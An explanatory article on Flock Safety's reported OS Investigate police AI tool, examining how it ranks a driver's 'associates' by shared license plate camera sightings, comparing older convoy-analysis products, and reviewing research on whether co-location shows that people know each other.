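# How Flock's OS Investigate ranks a driver's "associates" by shared camera sightings

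## What is OS Investigate, and what did WIRED report about it?

OS Investigate, first called Nightshift, is an AI search tool for police. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company best known for its roadside license plate cameras, is developing it. An officer types a request in ordinary English or picks a prewritten one, and the software searches camera records and police files for matching vehicles or people. In August 2026, WIRED described the tool in detail, based on code from Flock's website. According to Kresak's (2026) summary of the findings, *This Flock AI Tool Finds You Without A Name Or Plate*, one function ranks a driver's "associates" by how often they appear with the driver at the same Flock camera.

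### The cameras and the network

A plate reader, which police and manufacturers also call an automated license plate reader (ALPR), is a camera with software that photographs each passing vehicle and converts its plate number to text. Each record, or plate read, contains the plate number, an image of the vehicle, some of its characteristics, and the date, time and place, according to Flock Safety's plate reader policy. The cameras do not use facial recognition or collect names, phone numbers or addresses, according to a Flock Safety fact sheet on the website of Westfield, Indiana.

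Reads enter the database without human review. According to the policy, the software occasionally misreads a plate, and users must check a reading before acting on it. In a search that counts repeated sightings, a misread removes a sighting from one vehicle's count and may add it to another plate's.

According to Flock Safety's *Is Flock Mass Surveillance?* (2026), each camera's view is only 40 to 70 feet wide, and each pass produces a single image of the vehicle's rear. A plate read therefore shows that a vehicle passed a point at a certain moment, but not who was driving or where the vehicle went between cameras.

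The reads are valuable to police because of the number of cameras. Flock had put up more than 120,000 around the United States by August 2026, according to *Flock tightens guardrails aimed at stopping cops* (Capelouto, 2026). Flock Safety (2025) said in a press release that its users included more than 6,000 communities, 5,000 law enforcement agencies and 1,000 businesses. Fortune (2026) reported that thousands of police agencies in 49 states can search and share the data.

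Each customer owns the reads from its cameras and chooses who else may search them. According to Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a statement by the chief executive, Garrett Langley, a department can share with one other department, every agency within a given radius (ten miles, say), its whole state, or nobody. It can also join National Lookup, a network whose members can search one another's cameras across the country, but only for one complete plate number at a time. Flock has switched National Lookup off in states such as California that forbid sharing across state lines. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) cites Flock's own figure that 75% of its police customers have joined the network.

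These rules could limit a search for a vehicle's companions. According to Langley, National Lookup takes a known plate and returns the places where cameras recorded it. It does not return the other plates that passed the same cameras, which a search for companions needs. If OS Investigate follows the same rules, an associate search would cover a department's own cameras and any that other agencies share with it directly, which could still include a whole state. It is not publicly known whether OS Investigate follows them.

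Such a search looks for co-occurrences. Two vehicles co-occur when one camera records them within a set time of each other, called the time window. Suppose a camera records a gray sedan at 8:02:10 and a white pickup at 8:02:50. They co-occur if the window is one minute, but not if it is thirty seconds. A single co-occurrence means almost nothing, since every car on a busy road co-occurs with the cars ahead of it and behind it. Police are interested in pairs that co-occur at several cameras or on many days.

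Flock already had a product that counted shared sightings before OS Investigate. The ACLU of South Dakota quotes Flock's marketing for a function called "Linked Vehicles" or "Convoy Search", which lets police "uncover vehicles frequently seen together". OS Investigate adds a conversational way to search and a direct connection from the resulting plates to records about people.

### A year of public demonstrations

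Many readers learned of WIRED's article through headlines about a secret tool, such as Slashdot's *Flock is Secretly Building a Powerful New Prompt-Based AI Tool for Police* (2026). Flock had already disclosed the tool's existence, though the details were new to the public. In August 2025, Flock announced Flock Intelligence, a set of AI features that let police search records and images in plain language, as Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025) reported at the time. *Amplified Intelligence* (Langley, 2025) presented "Night Shift" as one of these features and invited agencies to sign up for early access.

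Langley's example there was a detective who knows that thieves carry stolen goods across the Bay Bridge between San Francisco and Oakland each night. The detective describes the pattern, and the software looks for vehicles whose movements match it, runs further searches, and prepares a list of leads before the next shift. A lead is information that helps an investigator decide where to look and is not itself proof.

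At the 2025 conference of the International Association of Chiefs of Police, Langley demonstrated something closer to an associate search. Perry's *Up close*, an article Flock sponsored on the trade site Police1, quotes Langley on a case of armored truck robberies: search every camera in the city, find the cars that were tailing the trucks, check the department's records for prior arrests, and notify someone, all in under a minute. Here the truck is the target vehicle, and the search looks for its companions. Langley also promised that a human could retrace every step, because "In court, you can't say, 'The AI said he's a suspect.'"

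### How WIRED rebuilt the interface

The details of WIRED's investigation below come from other outlets' reports and excerpts of its article. These all rest on the same reporting, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

WIRED reporters Dhruv Mehrotra and Dell Cameron worked from files that Flock's login pages had exposed, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*. When someone opens a web application, the server sends the browser the text, forms and scripts needed to display it, and anyone who receives those files can read them. The reporters worked with the pseudonymous security and privacy researcher Buchodi to build a mock-up of the interface from the exposed files. The reporters never had access to the tool itself, according to Gizmodo's *Flock’s New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates*.

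They found 69 prewritten prompts, each of which an officer can edit before submitting. The Next Web gives two further counts: 19 prompts focus on patterns, and 14 need no plate, name or physical description. For those fourteen, the officer supplies a place, a period and a kind of behavior, and the tool returns whatever fits. Some of the searches in the press reports look like this:

| The officer supplies | The tool returns | Source |
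| --- | --- | --- |
| A plate | Vehicles that cameras recorded near it | The Next Web |
| A neighborhood, a run of days and certain hours | The vehicles most often there, as possible witnesses | Slashdot |
| A pattern of shop visits | Vehicles that went to three or more shops in three days | The Next Web |
| An area drawn on a map and a physical description | People who match | Slashdot |
| An arrest threshold: more than twice in two years, narcotics excepted | A map of those people's homes, police calls to each address, and background checks on three of them | Slashdot |

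The 14 prompts are about a fifth of the 69 prewritten ones, so most do start from something specific. An associate search starts from a vehicle, and The Next Web describes entering a plate and asking what was near it as ordinary police work. But the count is a weak guide to how officers would use the tool, because they can rewrite any prompt and feed the output of one search into the next. Nothing in the reported design would stop an officer from running an associate search on each plate the witness prompt returns.

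Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* points out that an officer can use the template to ask for witnesses without naming an incident. The template also covers the previous 14 days, twice the default storage period that Flock announced for its plate reads that same month.

According to Gizmodo, the searches exclude buses, semi-trucks, trailers and vans that belong to businesses. The witness prompt also excludes vehicles on a whitelist. These exclusions remove some traffic that would otherwise appear near everybody, such as a bus on a fixed route, and leave mostly private cars.

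### From plates to people

WIRED found a list of 45 tools, which are functions that the AI model can call while it works on an officer's request. The model reads the request, picks a function, receives the result and may then call another. According to the excerpt of WIRED's article on Slashdot, these functions access plate reads and camera data, arrest records, case files, 911 dispatch logs and ballistics results. They also access commercial databases with Social Security numbers, dates of birth, phone numbers, email addresses, relatives and associates.

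Officers can go from a search of camera records to a list of people. The cameras supply license plates, and another function matches a plate to a name and home address. With a name and date of birth, the officer can use a single command to run a background check, which Flock calls a "workup". It returns the person's vehicles and any earlier listings as a suspect, and a second screen shows relatives, phone numbers and online accounts.

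"Associates" has two meanings in this material. In the commercial databases, associates are people whom a data company has linked to somebody. In the ranking by shared cameras, an associate is a vehicle with enough co-occurrences with the target vehicle, and the drivers may never have met. Kresak writes of drivers' associates, but the cameras record vehicles. An officer who used both functions in one session could see the same word over two lists based on very different evidence.

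The form requires the officer to give a reason for the search. Gizmodo reports that the reason does not seem to need any particular length or detail.

People who reviewed the material for WIRED reacted differently. Noel Pichardo, a former police officer, called it "completely insane", as quoted by Engadget. An anonymous serving officer felt "slightly uncomfortable" about the witness search but thought police should use every tool they have. Buchodi expected the software to flag many innocent activities but also thought investigators might find it quite useful. Chad Marlow, an ACLU attorney, worried about the editable prompts, saying that asking an AI whether it sees any criminal patterns will produce different answers from telling it to find some.

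### What the files leave out

The Next Web notes that the files contained the prompts, search forms and workflows that Flock intended, but not the model's underlying instructions or the checks that Flock's servers apply. Both could change what the tool does in practice.

The instructions are text that a company gives its model before any user's request. Flock could use them to forbid certain searches, demand a case number, or make the model attach a caution to every associate list. It could also use them to push the model toward producing names. Server checks run after the officer presses the button, and the officer can't see them. The finding about the reason field is therefore weaker than it first sounds, because the server may reject a single letter that the browser form accepts. The server may also restrict which agencies, or which ranks within an agency, can call a given function. Developers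 often leave unfinished or abandoned features in the code they ship, so finding a function in the files does not prove that any officer can use it today.

The press reports also don't describe a real case in which an officer ran an associate search. The files are good evidence of what Flock set out to build, but much weaker evidence of what its test users can do now, and they provide no evidence of how often the results are right.

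The general picture is more credible because Flock did not dispute the features that WIRED described, as both The Next Web and Engadget note. It is also more credible because Langley had already shown an audience of police chiefs a search that goes from camera sightings to cars tailing a target, and then to arrest records.

### Flock's reply

Flock spokesperson Paris Lewbel told WIRED that the company is still building OS Investigate, that a few police agencies are trying it out, and that its features could change before a wider release, according to The Next Web. Gizmodo quotes Lewbel as saying that the product, which is separate from the plate readers, helps investigators "work across information their agencies already have access to". Agencies may well have access to each individual record already, but no agency holds an associate ranking before the search. The software creates the ranking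 from plate reads, most of which concern people whom nobody was investigating.

The reply should also be read alongside Flock's public statements. Flock Safety's *Safety Is a Fundamental Right*, a page still online in November 2026, says in an answer about facial recognition, "Flock cannot recognize, identify, or track individuals." Flock's page about mass surveillance goes further, saying that the company's plate readers "do not and cannot track vehicles, much less individual people".

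This is defensible for one camera taking one picture, but much harder to defend for the database. Sorting a single plate's reads by time gives a record, with gaps, of that vehicle's movements, and the functions Perry lists from Langley's demonstration include mapping "recent vehicle movement histories". OS Investigate, as WIRED describes it, then adds the driver's likely name and address. Only Lewbel's phrase "a separate product" reconciles the two positions, by implying that the cameras identify nobody and a different Flock product does. But the sentence on the website is about Flock, which also owns OS Investigate.

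### Since August 2026

In the same month as WIRED's article, the Washington Post reported on officers who had misused plate readers, and Flock announced new safeguards for the readers. In September WIRED published a second reconstruction, of part of the search interface that officers already use. The interface has tools for finding vehicles by type, color and other features, and warnings about possible mistakes, according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*.

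There seem to have been no public reports between September and early December 2026 that Flock had released OS Investigate, renamed it or changed its features. This is only weak evidence that nothing has changed, since Flock could alter a tool in limited testing without telling anyone outside the test.

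## How does the tool decide which vehicles are "associates"?

The tool counts how often the same cameras record another plate at about the same time as the target vehicle's, and keeps the plates that turn up often enough. The technology news site Decrypt seems to be the only outlet that has published numbers for this rule. The Next Web, Gizmodo and Engadget describe the tool from WIRED's findings but don't give the numbers, so an error in Decrypt's account would be hard to catch. Flock could also change any of the numbers before it releases the tool.

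### The reported rule

According to Decrypt, an associate search works like this:

1. The software collects the target vehicle's plate reads.
2. For each of those reads, it finds the other plates that the same camera recorded within two minutes.
3. It adds up the co-occurrences for each plate and keeps the plates that have three or more, above a confidence score of 0.75.
4. It returns at most 20 vehicles.

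A two-minute window is generous. At 30 miles an hour a car covers a mile in that time, so two vehicles can co-occur even if neither driver ever sees the other. This is sensible to allow because traffic lights separate cars that set out together, and a lookout might hang back on purpose. But the window also includes every other vehicle on that mile of road. If it runs both before and after the target, every plate the camera records in a four-minute period gains a co-occurrence each time the target is read.

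The minimum of three then removes most of those plates, because most cars that happen to pass near the target one day don't do so again. The remaining vehicles are likely to be those that travel with the target and those whose drivers use the same roads at the same hours.

### A worked example

Suppose an officer searches for the associates of a blue hatchback that cameras recorded six times in one week. Camera A, which the driver passes on the way to work, recorded it three times. Cameras B, C and D each recorded it once on Saturday, during a single trip to a garage. The driver's partner followed in a second car to give the driver a lift home.

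Two other cars appear in the records. One belongs to a stranger who commutes past camera A at about the same time each morning, and the other passed camera A once. In this invented table, a plus sign means the car passed the camera after the hatchback, and a minus sign means it passed before.

| Hatchback's read | Camera | Partner's car | Commuter's car | Car seen once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
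| Monday 7:42:10 | A | none | +75 seconds | none |
| Tuesday 7:41:50 | A | none | −45 seconds | none |
| Wednesday 7:44:30 | A | none | +110 seconds | +4 seconds |
| Saturday 10:15:00 | B | +8 seconds | none | none |
| Saturday 10:21:30 | C | +12 seconds | none | none |
| Saturday 10:29:00 | D | +9 seconds | none | none |
| Co-occurrences | | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Listed as an associate? | | Yes | Yes | No |

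If every read clears the confidence score, the partner's car and the stranger's car both go on the list with three co-occurrences each. The partner stayed within 12 seconds of the hatchback, while the stranger never came closer than 45 seconds. But as Decrypt describes the rule, a gap of 8 seconds and a gap of 110 seconds each add one to the total.

Time gaps between cars can also be misleading. The car that passed once was only four seconds behind the hatchback, closer than the partner ever came. The rule is right to leave that car out, because one close pass on a commuter road is weak evidence that the drivers are associated.

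### Details that would change the list

The confidence score is the hardest part of the rule to interpret. It might be the software's estimate of the probability that it read a plate correctly. Some characters look alike in photographs. Motorola Solutions' *VehicleManager 8.0 User Guide* (2025), a manual for a competing plate reader system, lists 1, I and L as one commonly confused group and 2, 7 and Z as another. If low sun on Tuesday reduced the score for the commuter's plate to 70%, the 0.75 cutoff would remove that read, and the commuter would drop off the list with only two co-occurrences left. On this interpretation, the score helps filter out misreads but doesn't indicate whether two drivers know each other.

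Alternatively, the score might measure the strength of the association. Two simple formulas could reasonably be called "confidence", and they give different lists from the same six reads of the target. The first is the share of the target's reads at which the other car also appeared. The partner and the commuter both score 3 out of 6, or 0.5, which is below 0.75, so the tool would list nobody. The second is the share of the other car's reads that fall near the target. Suppose cameras recorded the partner's car only on that Saturday trip, and the commuter's car on all five workdays. The partner would then score 3 out of 3 and the commuter 3 out of 5, so the tool would list only the partner.

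The AI model itself might also assign the score. In that case, the score would be a judgment expressed as a number, and it could change if the officer reworded the request. Whatever the score measures, an officer who saw 0.75 next to a plate could easily take it for a 75% chance that the two drivers are connected, though nothing in the reporting supports that interpretation.

It is also unclear from the reporting how far back the search goes. This matters because the minimum is fixed at three co-occurrences, and a longer search finds more of them. A commuter who passes within two minutes of the target on one workday in five would have about one co-occurrence in a seven-day search and stay off the list. A 30-day search would find about four and put the same commuter on it.

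Flock's storage period limits how far back the search can go. On August 13, 2026, Flock announced that it was cutting the default to seven days, according to The Next Web. The default was 30 days in about 2021, when Government Technology's *Flock Safety Gives Users Expanded Vehicle Location Abilities* described the system. An agency that stores its reads for longer than the default could search further back.

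The Saturday trip passed three cameras. If the tool counts each camera, the partner has three co-occurrences. If it counts each trip once, the partner has one and drops off the list, while the commuter, who passed on three separate mornings, stays. Counting by trip avoids overrating a single journey, but here it removes the real associate and keeps the wrong person. Counting different cameras instead of different days reverses this, because the partner still has three co-occurrences and the commuter, whom only camera A recorded, falls to one.

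The better way of counting depends on the investigation. A detective who suspects that several cars drove to a burglary together wants every camera that night to count, while one looking for a lasting relationship wants to count separate days. When two cameras are close together with no turning between them, nearly every car that passes the first will also pass the second, so the extra co-occurrence adds almost no information.

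How the tool treats busy roads could matter even more. Seeing two cars together on a farm road at three in the morning is much stronger evidence of a link than seeing two together on a highway at eight, because so few other cars are around. A plain count gives each pair one point. The only correction mentioned in the press reports is the filter for buses, semi-trucks, trailers and business vans, which doesn't account for traffic. It would keep the commuter in the example but remove a real accomplice who drove a van with a company's name on the side.

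The list is limited to 20 vehicles, but on a busy commuter route more than 20 might reach the minimum. Many of them could be tied at exactly three, and it is not known how the tool would choose among them. The partner in the example could lose a place to a stranger with four.

Finally, it is unclear from the reports whether the search returns plates or names. If it returns plates, the officer has to look up the names and can review the sightings first. If the tool adds names automatically, the officer sees the stranger who commutes past camera A listed by name as an associate. The name might not be the commuter's, since a plate leads to the registered owner, who may have lent the car to someone else.

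### Older convoy tools

Police have had software for this kind of search, usually called convoy analysis, for years. The makers of two older products have published their settings, which can be compared with the reported Flock rule.

iBase, a police intelligence database from the software company i2 Group, has a convoy analysis function. Its help page, *Convoy Analysis*, defines a co-occurrence as another vehicle passing the camera within 10 seconds before or after the target. The user can widen this window to at most five minutes and set the minimum number of co-occurrences anywhere from 1 to 10,000. The user also chooses whether to see every match or only the top few, which the software ranks by number of co-occurrences, and can restrict the search to certain hours of the day, such as 9:00 to 9:30.

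Decrypt's two minutes is twelve times i2's default, though well below its maximum. A ten-second window and a minimum of two co-occurrences give a much better result in the invented example. The partner's car keeps two co-occurrences, at 8 and 9 seconds, and goes on the list, while the commuter's car has none. But this depends on the partner having stayed close. If a red light had separated the two cars before camera B, and another before camera D, a ten-second search would have missed the partner as well.

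i2 Group gives an example of its own, and it shows how strongly the window affects the count. The target has the plate P2 DCM. A vehicle with the plate MJ75 LRV passed the same camera 1, 60, 49, 30 and 3 seconds after it, on three dates in 2022. At the default setting that makes two co-occurrences, and with a one-minute window it makes five. Three other vehicles in the table have one or two each, so under the rule that Decrypt describes, only MJ75 LRV could reach the list. All five of its sightings come from one camera, which fits a car that was following the target and equally well a neighbor who uses the same road.

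The intended uses listed on i2's page include finding vehicles that follow cash deliveries, travel with stolen cars, or have been tailing undercover police. The first use closely matches the armored truck search that Langley demonstrated in 2025. An armored truck's route is a good filter because the truck makes many stops that no ordinary commuter would share. The same method works much less well for a private car that goes to work and back.

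Motorola Solutions' guide to VehicleManager distinguishes two searches that the Flock reports combine. Convoy analysis uses fixed cameras, and the officer sets a time window in seconds and a minimum number of passes. Associate analysis uses mobile plate readers, such as those on patrol cars, and a time window in minutes. A patrol car records parked vehicles as it drives along a street or through a parking lot, so this search can find cars that park near each other. In a brochure, Motorola Solutions suggests convoy analysis for drug trafficking and associate analysis for car theft rings.

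Associate analysis also has a setting for minimum distance in miles. A new shared sighting counts toward the minimum number of locations only if it is far enough from an earlier one. This prevents two neighbors from becoming associates merely because a patrol car drives down their street every night. It would not exclude the partner's Saturday trip if the cameras were far enough apart. Decrypt's version of the Flock rule has no such condition, although the server could apply one that does not appear in the exposed files.

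VehicleManager also calculates how often a vehicle visits a location compared with other vehicles there, which is close to what a correction for busy roads would need, but the guide does not list that figure among the settings for finding associates. VehicleManager labels the results "Possible Associations", which is more cautious than Flock's wording. The printable report includes the criteria that put each vehicle on the list, so a defense lawyer or supervisor who had it could see whether the officer had used a time window of ten seconds or ten minutes.

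Flock has sold its own convoy search since about 2021. According to Government Technology, convoy analysis was part of an Advanced Search package that cost an agency $2,500 to $5,000 a year, depending on how many cameras it had. An officer entered a plate, and the software looked for vehicles that often traveled with that car. The article gives the example of thieves who arrive in one car, steal another, and leave in both. Searching the stolen car's plate might lead to the car they arrived in.

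This case is harder because the two cars may have been together only on the drive away, so the search can link them only if each camera on that trip counts as a separate sighting. Even then, a minimum of three shared sightings would miss thieves who pass only two cameras before they separate. The method works better on a crew that keeps a stolen car and uses it repeatedly.

Flock now sells the function as Convoy Search. Flock Safety's *Enhanced LPR*, a marketing page, recommends it for retail crime and trafficking cases under the heading "Uncover Accomplice Vehicles". A Flock Safety data sheet advertises the ability to identify "associate suspect vehicles". Both descriptions presuppose involvement that an investigator still has to establish. A count can show that two vehicles were often near each other, but "accomplice" also implies a crime and a shared purpose. The ACLU objects that such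 searches use the cameras to generate suspicion, not only to follow up on suspicion police already have.

Flock's critics describe the function more carefully than its marketing does. Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects police search logs through public records requests, warns on its *Search Types* page that the links in a Convoy Search may be coincidental. The page lists Convoy Search as part of Flock's main search tool, which covers an agency's own cameras and those shared with it. Flock's statewide and national lookups are a separate tool, which makes it more likely that an associate search in OS Investigate is also limited to an agency's own and shared cameras.

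The logs also record convoy searches as a separate type, so an auditor can count them. Have I Been Flocked's *Who Is Flock Intelligence?* examined the 2025 records of the police department in Dunwoody, Georgia. An organization named Flock Intelligence searched the department's cameras 606 times between August and December, and 24 of those were convoy searches, nearly all in September. Have I Been Flocked concludes that someone outside the police was tracking vehicles. Product testing seems at least as likely, because Flock announced a set of AI features under the same name that August. It is not clear whether the log would have a separate entry for an associate search that an AI model runs in the middle of a longer task.

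In December 2013 the Washington Post reported, from documents that Edward Snowden had leaked, that the US National Security Agency was using the same idea on phones. Its CO-TRAVELER tools searched phone location records for people whose movements crossed those of a known target, to find associates the agency did not yet know about. A cell tower covers a far larger area than the 40 to 70 feet of road in view of a Flock camera, so one shared tower is weaker evidence than one shared camera. But a phone produces many more location records than a license plate does, and it usually stays with one person, while a family may share a car.

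### What OS Investigate adds

Flock began selling convoy analysis in about 2021, and the count of shared sightings is the oldest part of OS Investigate. The new tool changes how an officer asks for the count and what the software can do with the result. Gizmodo contrasts OS Investigate with the original business of plate readers, which was to check passing plates against lists of vehicles that police already suspected, but Flock had already moved beyond that model with convoy analysis.

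An officer using iBase has to choose a time window and a minimum count, or at least look at the boxes that contain them, and can tighten these settings if the search returns too many vehicles. This makes it fairly obvious that the list depends on the settings. In OS Investigate, the officer can ask in an ordinary sentence which cars travel with a certain plate, and the model and its functions supply the settings. According to The Next Web, critics worry that officers will treat a flimsy correlation as the result of an ordinary record lookup because a prewritten prompt produced it.

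The wording of the request may also affect the rule. If the numbers that Decrypt reports are fixed in a function, the officer's phrasing won't change them. If the model passes them to the function as settings, an officer who asks for "any car that might be connected" could get a wider window or a lower minimum than one who asks for "cars clearly traveling together". If the numbers are part of a prewritten prompt, the officer can edit them. Flexible settings are not a fault in themselves, since iBase has always had them, but iBase users know what the settings are.

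Motorola Solutions also has a chat search, called Assist. According to its guide, Assist can search only for vehicle detections from the past 90 days and does not support requests for advanced analytics, which include convoy and associate analysis. An officer can find a car through the chat, but must then open its record and choose the analysis separately. The extra step is a minor inconvenience, but it means the officer knows when a search for one car has become a search for the cars around it.

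In OS Investigate, the model can combine the associate ranking with arrest records on its own. An officer might ask which cars travel with the blue hatchback and whether any of their owners have arrests for burglary. The model could run the associate ranking, look up the owner of each listed plate, search the arrest records for those names, and summarize what it found. The officer would see a single answer that relies on a ranking by shared cameras. If the summary names only the owners who have arrests, the officer may not learn how weak the co-occurrences were, or how many other cars had just as many.

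The model could also run the ranking again on each associate it finds. If a plate has 20 associates and each of those has up to 20 more, the search could reach 420 vehicles, or fewer if the lists overlap. Flock's servers may limit this. An investigator could do the same by hand with the older tools, but would have to enter the plates and would have time to notice how far the search had strayed from the first car.

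Flock was working on linking plates to people before OS Investigate. *The Unblinking Network*, a personal blog post by Hinds, describes an earlier Flock product called Nova that was meant to let an officer "jump from LPR to person" and map that person's associates. OS Investigate links a plate to its owner, the owner's relatives and, according to Engadget, the owner's friends.

For the commuter in the example, three passes by camera A could lead to a name, then an address, and then the names of family members who have never driven on that road. The database may list the right owner for the plate and the right relatives for the owner, but that doesn't strengthen the original inference from three sightings that the commuter is connected to the hatchback's driver.

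The friends in the commercial records are associates only by the data companies' definition. A data company might connect two people because they once shared an address or phone number. A former roommate who moved away ten years ago could be on that list without ever passing a camera that recorded the target. The commuter would be only on the camera list, and the driver's partner would probably be on both.

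A name on both lists is more interesting to an investigator than a name on only one, because address records can be out of date and unrelated cars can pass the same cameras in ordinary traffic, but the same error is unlikely to affect both lists. This helps only if the officer can tell which list a name came from. If the model merges the lists and reports that the hatchback's driver has 30 "known associates", the officer can't tell the partner from the former roommate or the commuter.

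## Does being recorded together show that people know each other?

Being recorded together repeatedly is good evidence that two people know each other if it happens in many unrelated places, or at hours when few others are around, but poor evidence if they simply share a daily route. A plain count of sightings doesn't show which is the case.

An officer could read four different claims into an associate list, and each needs its own evidence:

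- The cars were near each other.
- The cars traveled together, because the drivers had arranged it or one was following the other.
- The drivers know each other.
- The drivers are committing crimes together.

Unless a plate is misread, plate reads show directly that two cars were near each other. In the invented example of the blue hatchback, the partner's car and the commuter's car were both near the hatchback, but only the partner traveled with it and knows its driver. Most of the relevant research is about whether people know each other, and it mainly tracks phones, bus cards and online accounts, not cars.

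### Studies that inferred friendship

In *Inferring Social Ties from Geographic Coincidences* (2010), Crandall and colleagues measured how often people who repeatedly appear in the same places are friends. They used photos from the sharing site Flickr that had a recorded time and location. They divided the world into squares about 100 kilometers on a side and counted, for each pair of users, the squares in which both had taken a photo within a day of each other. They then checked whether the two were Flickr contacts, which they used as a proxy for friendship.

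According to Gizmodo, any two users had a 0.0134% chance of being contacts, or about 1 in 7,500. The chance rose to about 1% with two shared squares, 5% with three, and nearly 60% with five.

Three is also the minimum that Decrypt reports for Flock's tool. In the Flickr data, 95% of the pairs with three matches were not contacts, though some may have known each other without using the contact list. Two people are also much less likely to match by accident on Flickr than at a roadside camera. To get five matches, they had to take photos in five different regions, on nearly the same day each time. Further matches in the same region did not count. Counted that way, the partner and the commuter would each have one match, because all four cameras are in the same area.

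A simple model by Crandall and colleagues shows how a few coincidences can greatly raise the odds that two people are friends. In the model, 7,500 people each have exactly one friend in the group, and there are 100 places to go. Each day, a pair of friends has a 5% chance of going out together. Otherwise, everyone picks a place at random. Two strangers then end up in the same place on 1% of days, and two friends on about 6%. Each day that a pair coincides therefore multiplies the odds that they are friends by about six. The odds start at about 1 in 7,500, and after five such days in a row they are roughly even.

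The model depends on strangers choosing where they go independently of each other, which commuters don't do. Suppose two drivers live on the same street, work in the same district and pass camera A together on half of all workdays. They would do this whether or not they knew each other, so each new sighting multiplies the odds that they do by about one. From fifty sightings, an investigator could learn a lot about the drivers' working hours but almost nothing about their relationship.

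Crandall and colleagues made a second version of the model in which friends live in the same area and so choose similar destinations even when they go out separately. This is realistic, but it means that some coincidences between friends reflect a shared neighborhood rather than a meeting. People also like to upload photos from concerts and other big events, where thousands of strangers take photos too. Gizmodo reported that correcting for such biases remained a challenge.

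Eagle, Pentland and Lazer had richer data for their 2009 study. They gave phones to 94 students and staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The phones logged calls, locations and which other phones were nearby, and the participants separately reported who their friends were. The researchers could correctly infer 95% of the friendships from the phone data alone.

Time together in the evening or at the weekend was especially useful for identifying friends, because colleagues spend the working day near each other whether they are friends or not. But according to Pham, Shahabi and Liu's summary of the results in *EBM*, communication between two people predicted friendship best, followed by the number of places they had in common and their proximity. Plate readers don't record calls, so an associate search lacks the strongest of these predictors.

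Both research teams also had a list of friendships to check their inferences against, so they could learn which patterns of meeting go with friendship among the people they studied and measure how often they were wrong. Plate reads come with no such list. A threshold of three sightings may be too low in one town and too high in another, and a department would have no easy way to find out.

### Familiar strangers

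A familiar stranger is someone a person sees repeatedly but may never have spoken to, such as the man who always waits at the same bus stop. Sun, Axhausen and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding metropolitan patterns of daily encounters*, measured how common these repeated encounters are, using a week of smart card records from Singapore's buses. The records covered more than 20 million trips by 2,895,750 anonymous passengers, about 55% of the resident population. They counted an encounter when two passengers were on the same bus at the same time.

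A passenger encountered about 50 people per trip. Over the five weekdays, 18.7 million pairs of passengers encountered each other more than once, about 2.5 times on average. About 1.6 million people were in at least one of these pairs, which works out to roughly 23 other passengers each.

Routine explains most of this. About three quarters of the repeat encounters came close to 24, 48, 72 or 96 hours after the previous one. Repeats were more common in the morning than in the afternoon, when people's schedules vary more. Sun and colleagues also found that passengers with the fewest repeated encounters per hour of travel varied the times of their trips by about 50 minutes on average, while those with the most varied them by less than 15 minutes.

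If the same holds for drivers, people with regular schedules will tend to have the longest associate lists. A nurse who leaves home at 6:40 every morning would have more "associates" than a burglar who keeps irregular hours.

Nobody knows how many of the study's 18.7 million pairs were strangers. Some must have been couples, classmates or coworkers riding together, and Scientific American pointed out that the researchers couldn't determine whether two passengers had even seen each other. So the bus data can't provide an error rate for an associate search. It does show that timetables and working hours ordinarily put the same two people in the same place repeatedly, and that this happened to millions of pairs in one city in one week.

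Buses produce more repeats than private cars would, because they gather people who would otherwise have traveled minutes apart. But two passengers count only if they are on the same bus. The two-minute window reported for Flock is much looser, which would increase repeats among cars.

In the Singapore network, a chain of shared bus rides linked any two of the 783,247 passengers with the most repeated encounters in about three steps on average. If an officer or the AI model looked up the associates of a vehicle's associates in a network like that one, a few rounds of searching would reach people all over the city.

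*Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* used a rule much like Flock's to find people who are *not* friends. It compared what a person's friends reveal about that person's movements with what mere co-location reveals. The study linked people who had checked in at the same place within a set time of each other, an hour in the main results, and ranked them by how often this happened. It identified friendships from separate information, such as friend lists on social networks or, for phone users, calls in both directions. An associate search uses only co-location, without separate information about who is friends with whom.

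### Correcting the count

A raw count gives every meeting equal weight. Pham and colleagues give the example of two people who study in the same library at about the same time every day. They would have a very high count without knowing each other, while a few meetings in a small private place would be better evidence of friendship. *Measuring Large-Scale Social Networks with High Resolution* summarizes a similar finding by Cranshaw and colleagues, who compared people's meetings with their Facebook friendships. Meetings in places with many different visitors were weaker evidence of friendship than meetings in places that only a few people used.

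In 2013, Pham and colleagues proposed a score that corrects the count in two ways. They called it an entropy-based model. Entropy measures how evenly something is spread over a set of possibilities.

One correction, diversity, rewards pairs who meet in many different places. For each place, let *p* be the share of the pair's meetings that happened there. Then:

*D* = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

*D* can be understood as an effective number of meeting places. Five meetings in five places give a *D* of 5, and five meetings in four places give 3.79. If all the meetings are in one place, *D* is 1, no matter how many there are. In another of their examples, one pair has met 20 times, 19 of them in two crowded places, and another has met 12 times across five places. The first pair ranks higher by raw count, but its diversity is only 2.35, compared with 4.90 for the second.

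The other correction, weighted frequency, discounts crowded places. Applying the same formula to a place's visitors, with *p* as each visitor's share of the visits, gives an effective number of visitors, *V*. If *c* is the number of times the pair met at that place, then:

*F* = Σ *c*/*V*

A meeting at a house that four people visit equally often counts as a quarter of a point, while a meeting at a café with 1,000 equally regular customers counts as a thousandth of a point.

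The partner and the commuter from the earlier example are a good test because both had a plain count of three. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass camera A, 100 pass each of cameras B and C, and 50 pass camera D, and that the vehicles at each camera all pass it equally often.

| | Partner's car | Commuter's car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where it met the hatchback | B, C and D, once each | A, three times |
| Raw count | 3 | 3 |
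| Diversity (*D*) | 3 | 1 |
| Weighted frequency (*F*) | 1/100 + 1/100 + 1/50 = 0.04 | 3/1,000 = 0.003 |

The partner now scores higher on both corrected measures, by a factor of 13 on weighted frequency. The final score is a weighted sum of the two measures after rescaling, with weights that the researchers learned from known friendships. In the version that worked best, the weights were 0.48 for diversity and 0.52 for weighted frequency.

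Pham and colleagues tested the score on Gowalla, a social network whose users "checked in" at places to tell their friends where they were. The data contained 6.4 million check-ins by 196,591 users and their lists of friends. The researchers set the weights using data from the western United States and tested them on data from the eastern part. At one setting, 80% of the predicted pairs were friends on Gowalla, and the predictions included 70% of all the friendships. At a looser setting, the predictions included 82% of the friendships, but only 70% of the predicted pairs were friends.

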